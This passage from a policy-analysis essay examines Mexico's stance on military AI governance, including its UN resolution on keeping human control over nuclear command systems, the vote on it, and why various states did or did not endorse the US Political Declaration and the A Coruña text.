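Delegates gave Waldersee two reasons for the low number. Some countries hesitated because of tensions between the United States and its European allies. Others were uncomfortable with endorsing more concrete policies, said Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process. The second reason doesn't fit Mexico well, because it wants rules that are more concrete and binding. Its objection to the word "responsible" fits better, and in this case Mexico had already put that objection in writing the year before. But no known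 statement from Mexico gives this or any other reason for not endorsing the A Coruña text.

### The resolution on nuclear command

While the REAIM process was losing support, Mexico started its own initiative on military AI at the UN. On 8 October 2025, its acting head of mission, Alicia Buenrostro Massieu, told the First Committee that AI could one day make decisions on the use of nuclear weapons, and proposed that the committee address the danger urgently (*Intervención de la Emb. Alicia Buenrostro Massieu*, 2025). She said Mexico was concerned about algorithms replacing people in critical decisions about warfare generally, so it also wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons "without delay or preconditions".

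Mexico has long supported nuclear disarmament. The 1967 treaty that made Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone was drafted in Mexico City (Anduiza, *Latin America's Long Game*, 2026). Mexico led the new UN resolution on AI in nuclear command systems with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta (fundsforNGOs, *Understanding the UN's Groundbreaking Resolution on AI in Nuclear Command Systems*, 2025). In a UN transcript, a delegate who appears to represent Egypt thanks Mexico for its leadership in tabling the draft.

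The UN General Assembly's resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), concerns nuclear command, control and communications, the systems that detect an attack, carry information to leaders and transmit their orders. The Assembly warns that AI could distort the information leaders receive and shorten the time they have to respond. It also cites hacking, automation bias and hallucinations, in which an AI system produces false output. Any of these could lead to an accidental or unauthorized launch.

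In the first operative paragraph, the Assembly "demands" that human control and oversight be maintained over these systems, including those that use AI. It then urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that such systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on using nuclear weapons, and to report voluntarily to relevant forums on how they are carrying this out. Finally, it calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures.

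The Assembly did not prohibit AI in nuclear command. In *We Can Build Bunkers for the "Balance of Terror"*, an editorial in a civil society newsletter on the First Committee, Acheson (2025) called the draft an important step but noted that its language does not necessarily rule out such use. Acheson also criticized the suggestion that AI might help with disarmament, for example by improving verification.

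Mexico's own objection could apply to this text, which is non-binding and sets conditions for the careful use of AI in nuclear weapons. That might look like tacit acceptance of both the weapons and the use of AI in them. Mexico and its partners addressed this in the drafting. The phrase "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" appears four times, the preamble adds that reducing nuclear risks is no substitute for disarmament, and the word "responsible" does not appear. Mexico is thus willing to promote a non-binding text on military AI, at least when the text states a larger legal or political goal and every UN member can vote on it.

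### Who opposed it, and what followed

The First Committee approved the draft on 6 November 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. On 1 December the full Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

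Six of those nine have nuclear weapons. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) points out that no nuclear-armed state voted in favor, so China, India and Pakistan presumably abstained. Opposition to human control itself is unlikely to explain the votes of France, the UK and the US, since the resolution takes note of French and British policy to keep humans in control and of a similar joint US–Chinese affirmation in November 2024. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* links the US vote to President Trump's aim of winning a "race" for dominance in AI.

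The other votes that day suggest that nuclear weapons divided states more than AI did. A general resolution on military AI, which set up informal exchanges in Geneva, passed by 167 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions. Mexico was not among the ten states that opposed it or abstained. A resolution supporting the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons received 119 votes in favour, almost the same as Mexico's text, and 45 against. At least 36 of those 45 opponents did not vote against Mexico's resolution, whose wording many states under nuclear protection could tolerate but not support.

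The Assembly put the subject on the agenda of its next session, which began in September 2026. It is unclear whether Mexico brought a second text to it. Anduiza wrote that month that Latin America was pushing to keep AI out of nuclear command systems, a more ambitious goal than the demand for human control in resolution 80/23.

Mexico, a party to the nuclear ban treaty, continued to raise the issue among the treaty's supporters. Braulio Fausto, a disarmament adviser at Mexico's UN mission, spoke about the risks of AI in nuclear weapons systems at a forum in New York on 29 November (Karim (2026), *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*). At the end of the treaty's first review conference on 4 December, its 75 supporting countries called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control (Lederer (2026), *UN conference warns nuclear nations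 against AI use*). All nine of those states had boycotted the conference.

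## Why did other supporters of a treaty endorse the declaration?

A government can want a treaty on autonomous weapons and still endorse the US Declaration. Austria has led the push for a treaty at the UN and also ran one of the declaration's working groups. Belgium and Ireland joined Mexico in proposing treaty talks in 2026, and both were on the U.S. State Department's November 2023 list of endorsing states.

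### Austria and Ireland

Austria is the only one of these governments known to have given a reason. In its 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General on military AI, Austria wrote that the technology is developing rapidly and affects all states, so governments need ways to exchange experiences and best practices, and that it had endorsed the declaration "in this regard". By then Germany had joined Austria as co-chair of the working group on oversight, and the two had been helping members compare policies. Austria also repeated in the submission that it wants a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

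Austria treats the two efforts as compatible. In 2024 it called the US and REAIM processes "complementary and valuable paths" to understanding the military uses of AI and autonomy more broadly. At the UN consultations in New York in May 2025, Austria (2025) said that both processes help create momentum for regulating autonomous weapons, but that only a binding instrument could resolve the legal problems. Alexander Kmentt, the Austrian ambassador in Geneva, told Asian governments in April 2026 that a single forum is not enough for all the issues military AI raises (Kmentt (2026), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini-Symposium*).

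Austria's remarks on legal reviews suggest how the declaration and a treaty could work together. Its working group covered such reviews, but Austria argued in New York that a review is only as effective as the rules are specific. Government lawyers with only general principles to apply can approve almost any weapon that has some lawful use. On this view, the declaration encourages states to hold reviews, and a treaty would give the reviewers specific rules to apply.

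Ireland has said less about its reasons. In December 2023 the government listed its endorsement alongside its work in the expert group and its co-sponsorship of Austria's UN resolution, according to Irish parliamentary records (Oireachtas (2023)). It also said that nobody should develop, deploy or use weapons without human control, which is stricter than anything in the declaration. The following April it reported that it had attended the first plenary and that it used such meetings to raise "fundamental legal and ethical concerns" about autonomous force (Oireachtas (2024)). Ireland may therefore have joined partly to press its own view among the endorsing states, though it did not say so.

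Austria, Belgium and Ireland were also acting in line with most of their neighbors when they endorsed the declaration, whereas most Latin American governments stayed out. The European Union called the work under the US Declaration a "valuable contribution", and all of its member states endorsed the REAIM texts of 2023 and 2024.

### The Dominican Republic and Panama

The Dominican Republic, which endorsed the US Declaration by March 2024, is a closer comparison with Mexico. It is also a less certain one, because the evidence that it wants a treaty is indirect: Bonnie Docherty and Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch report in Just Security's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations* that nearly every country in Latin America and the Caribbean endorsed the Belén Communiqué.

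No known Dominican statement explains the endorsement. The Dominican Republic has since joined at least two other US-led initiatives. In October 2024 it signed the Artemis Accords, a set of principles for civil space exploration, and in March 2026 it joined a regional declaration on fighting drug traffickers, according to RANE's *U.S. and Allies Agree on Aggressive Approach Against Latin American Drug Trafficking* (2026). Good relations with Washington may have mattered more than any view about autonomous weapons, but this is a guess based on only these three endorsements.

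Panama probably endorsed the declaration too. It was not on the November 2023 list of endorsers, but in September 2024 its foreign ministry posted a full Spanish translation, *Declaración política sobre uso responsable de inteligencia artificial y autonomía*. Endorsing states promise to make their commitment public, and posting the text would be one way to do that. The timing also fits, since the number of endorsers rose from 54 to 58 between March and December 2024. But the document contains only the declaration, with no statement that Panama had endorsed it.

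### The treaty supporters that stayed out

Brazil, Chile and Costa Rica were absent from the November 2023 list. Costa Rica had hosted the Belén conference nine months earlier, and Brazil and Chile had written the 2021 treaty paper with Mexico. None of the three is known to have endorsed the declaration since, although the later counts don't name every state.

The seven states that proposed treaty talks in October 2026 are a small comparison group. The table shows each state's position on the US Declaration and the A Coruña text, using the list of endorsers from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

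| State | Endorsed the US Declaration? | Endorsed the A Coruña text? |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | Yes | Yes |
| Belgium | Yes | Yes |
| Ireland | Yes | Yes |
| Panama | Probably, in 2024 | Yes |
| Brazil | Not by November 2023; no later endorsement known | No |
| New Zealand | Not by November 2023; no later endorsement known | No |
| Mexico | No endorsement known | No |

The two columns match almost exactly. Spain hosted the A Coruña summit and the US did not endorse its text, so reluctance to follow Washington cannot fully explain the choices of Brazil, New Zealand and Mexico. They may have broader doubts about texts on "responsible" military AI that groups of states adopt outside the UN. But the comparison covers only seven states, and three of the four that endorsed the A Coruña text belong to the European Union.

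Kmentt names a somewhat larger group of 11 states that put forward the first UN resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, and they were similarly split over the A Coruña text. Austria, Belgium, Ireland, the Philippines and Switzerland endorsed it, while Brazil, Costa Rica, Mexico, New Zealand, Sierra Leone and Sri Lanka did not. Outside this group, Chile, Ecuador and Panama also endorsed it, so the split was not simply between Europe and Latin America.

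Brazil was willing to work with the US on military AI at the UN. In October 2024, it and 21 other states, including the US, Austria, Belgium and Chile, sponsored a draft resolution (UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024)). Palayer and Bruun describe that resolution as carrying the spirit of the Seoul summit's text into the UN. This suggests that Brazil cared about where governments wrote such texts at least as much as about their content. Mexico did not sponsor the resolution, but it did not vote against it or abstain either.

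### Do voluntary texts help or hinder a treaty?

The main critics of the US Declaration are Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups that Human Rights Watch co-founded. Their best argument is that governments can adopt a voluntary text instead of a treaty. Wareham told the expert group in March 2023 that such texts may appeal to governments that oppose new law but want to look as though they are "doing something" (*Statement to Convention on Conventional Weapons GGE Meeting*). She also feared that the US and Dutch texts could encourage investment in autonomous weapons, because both accept such weapons as long as states comply with existing law and principles.

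Stop Killer Robots added that the US was retreating from its own position. In a joint proposal with five allies at the UN, the US had recognized that states must prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. The group pointed out in *USA announces feeble Political Declaration* (2023) that the February 2023 declaration did neither. The November revision did not add a prohibition.

Some later events support the critics. Klare's *Dueling Views on AI, Autonomous Weapons* (2023) reports that within weeks of the declaration's launch, the US and four allies gave the expert group a proposal that drew heavily on it. In November 2026 the US offered a non-binding text as its alternative to a treaty. A voluntary text also leaves open who answers for an unlawful attack. Because it has no legal force, it cannot remove the legal obstacles to holding operators criminally liable for a machine's unpredictable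 actions, or programmers liable under civil law, which Human Rights Watch describes in its *Opening Statement to Oireachtas Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

But there is little sign that the declaration weakened support for a treaty. Austria, Belgium and Ireland kept campaigning for one after they endorsed the declaration, and Austria's parliament passed an all-party motion for a treaty a month after the first plenary. The US and Russia had opposed a treaty long before 2023, and the US turned against the UN resolutions on autonomous weapons only after it had let the declaration lapse. The claim about investment is also hard to test, since armed forces had other reasons to buy these weapons, including what they saw in Ukraine.

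The critics accept some voluntary texts. In *Explosive Weapons in Populated Areas* (2025), Human Rights Watch and IHRC, a Harvard law clinic, praise the 2022 political declaration on that subject for committing states to specific steps against civilian harm. Their case against the US Declaration therefore depends mostly on its content. They would need to show that a weak voluntary text is worse than none, which is harder than showing that it is weak.

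The defenders' best argument is that a treaty on autonomous weapons would leave out much of what armed forces do with AI, such as software that recommends targets to a human commander. Palayer and Bruun note that reported uses of AI in Gaza and Ukraine have made military AI a pressing issue, and Steene and Jenks stress that the US Declaration covers more than weapons. A state that cares about such software has a reason to endorse the Declaration whatever happens to the treaty.

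Defenders can also argue that the declaration moved faster than the expert group. The US won 45 endorsements within nine months of launching its first draft, while the expert group, which began work in 2017, did not agree on the elements of an instrument until 2026. CNAS called the revised declaration a blueprint for a growing consensus. Breaking Defense reported that American officials also valued the chance for governments to discuss military AI privately, without the campaign groups that attend REAIM summits. Madeline Mortelmans, a Pentagon official, said the aim was to make the declaration "not just a piece of paper" by building states' ability to meet its standards.

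Voluntary declarations are vulnerable when their sponsor loses interest, as the US did in 2025. Even those with active supporters can struggle to produce results. In February 2024, campaigners surveyed the 84 states that had endorsed the explosive weapons declaration, and only 17 replied. Almost all of those had circulated the text and named someone responsible for it, but they reported few activities directly related to its commitments, according to INEW's *The Political Declaration on Explosive Weapons*. The next year, 32 of 89 replied to a survey by the Explosive Weapons Monitor (2025). States that didn't reply may still be carrying out their commitments, but outsiders have little way to know.

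Defenders of the US Declaration are right that it does not prevent a treaty. Austria hoped it would also help bring one about, but that is less clear. Some of the wording that the expert group adopted in 2026 may have been familiar because of the declaration, but the declaration did not change the US position on binding rules. On the evidence so far, it probably had little effect on the chances of a treaty.

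### Does Mexico avoid voluntary or US-led texts?

Mexico has joined texts of both kinds. It endorsed the explosive weapons declaration in November 2022, and it signed the Artemis Accords on 20 December 2021, according to NASA's *List of the Signatories by Date*. Andrés Manuel López Obrador was president both times and when the US opened its revised declaration to endorsement in November 2023, so a change of government cannot explain the different decisions.

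Mexico helped write the explosive weapons declaration. According to the country profile *Mexico*, the government spoke for eight Latin American countries at the first consultations in Geneva in 2019, then worked with Chile on detailed amendments in 2020 and 2021. The two countries wanted a core commitment to avoid using explosive weapons with wide-area effects in towns and cities. They also asked to remove qualifying words that weakened the text and to make follow-up meetings open and inclusive. Mexico is not known to have had a similar role in drafting the US Declaration.

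Mexico and Chile also argued that the declaration had to make clear how humanitarian law applies to explosive weapons in populated areas, because it would not be enough for states to declare their respect for the law. By that standard the US Declaration is weak, since it leaves each state to decide what the law requires of an autonomous weapon. The two governments added that their core commitment would be a regulation, not a prohibition, so Mexico does not insist that a political text ban anything.

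Mexico was also seeking a political declaration on explosive weapons, not a treaty, so it had no stronger proposal of its own to protect. On autonomous weapons, it had its proposal for a treaty. Brazil and Costa Rica were in the same position. *List of endorsing states* (2022), from Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs, includes both among the early endorsers of the explosive weapons text, and both wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons. Ireland wanted one too but still endorsed the US Declaration. It describes the explosive weapons declaration as something that "complements the CCW" (Ireland (2025)).

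The US-led Artemis Accords on space are a better test of Mexico's attitude to American leadership. Mexico was the 14th state to sign, 14 months after the US and seven others, so it accepted a text that other governments had already finished. Brazil and New Zealand also signed in 2021. These are the three sponsors of the 2026 treaty proposal that appear to have stayed out of the US Declaration, yet they joined the Accords years before Austria, Belgium and Panama, which signed in 2024. Ireland had not signed by May 2025.

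The accords differ from the US Declaration in two ways that probably mattered to Mexico. They concern civil exploration, so signing them did not mean approving any use of weapons. They also build on the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, so a binding treaty was in place before the voluntary principles. Mexico's 2025 objection to the word "responsible" would therefore not apply to them.

Mexico may still be wary of US-led texts on military matters in particular. In March 2026 it did not join the regional declaration on drug trafficking that the US defense secretary signed with military officials from across Latin America and the Caribbean. But RANE links membership of that group to ideological closeness to President Trump and notes that Mexico, Brazil and Colombia had left-wing leaders. Mexico's absence is therefore poor evidence of how it viewed a Biden administration declaration more than two years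 earlier. Costa Rica joined the 2026 group but is not known to have endorsed the US Declaration.
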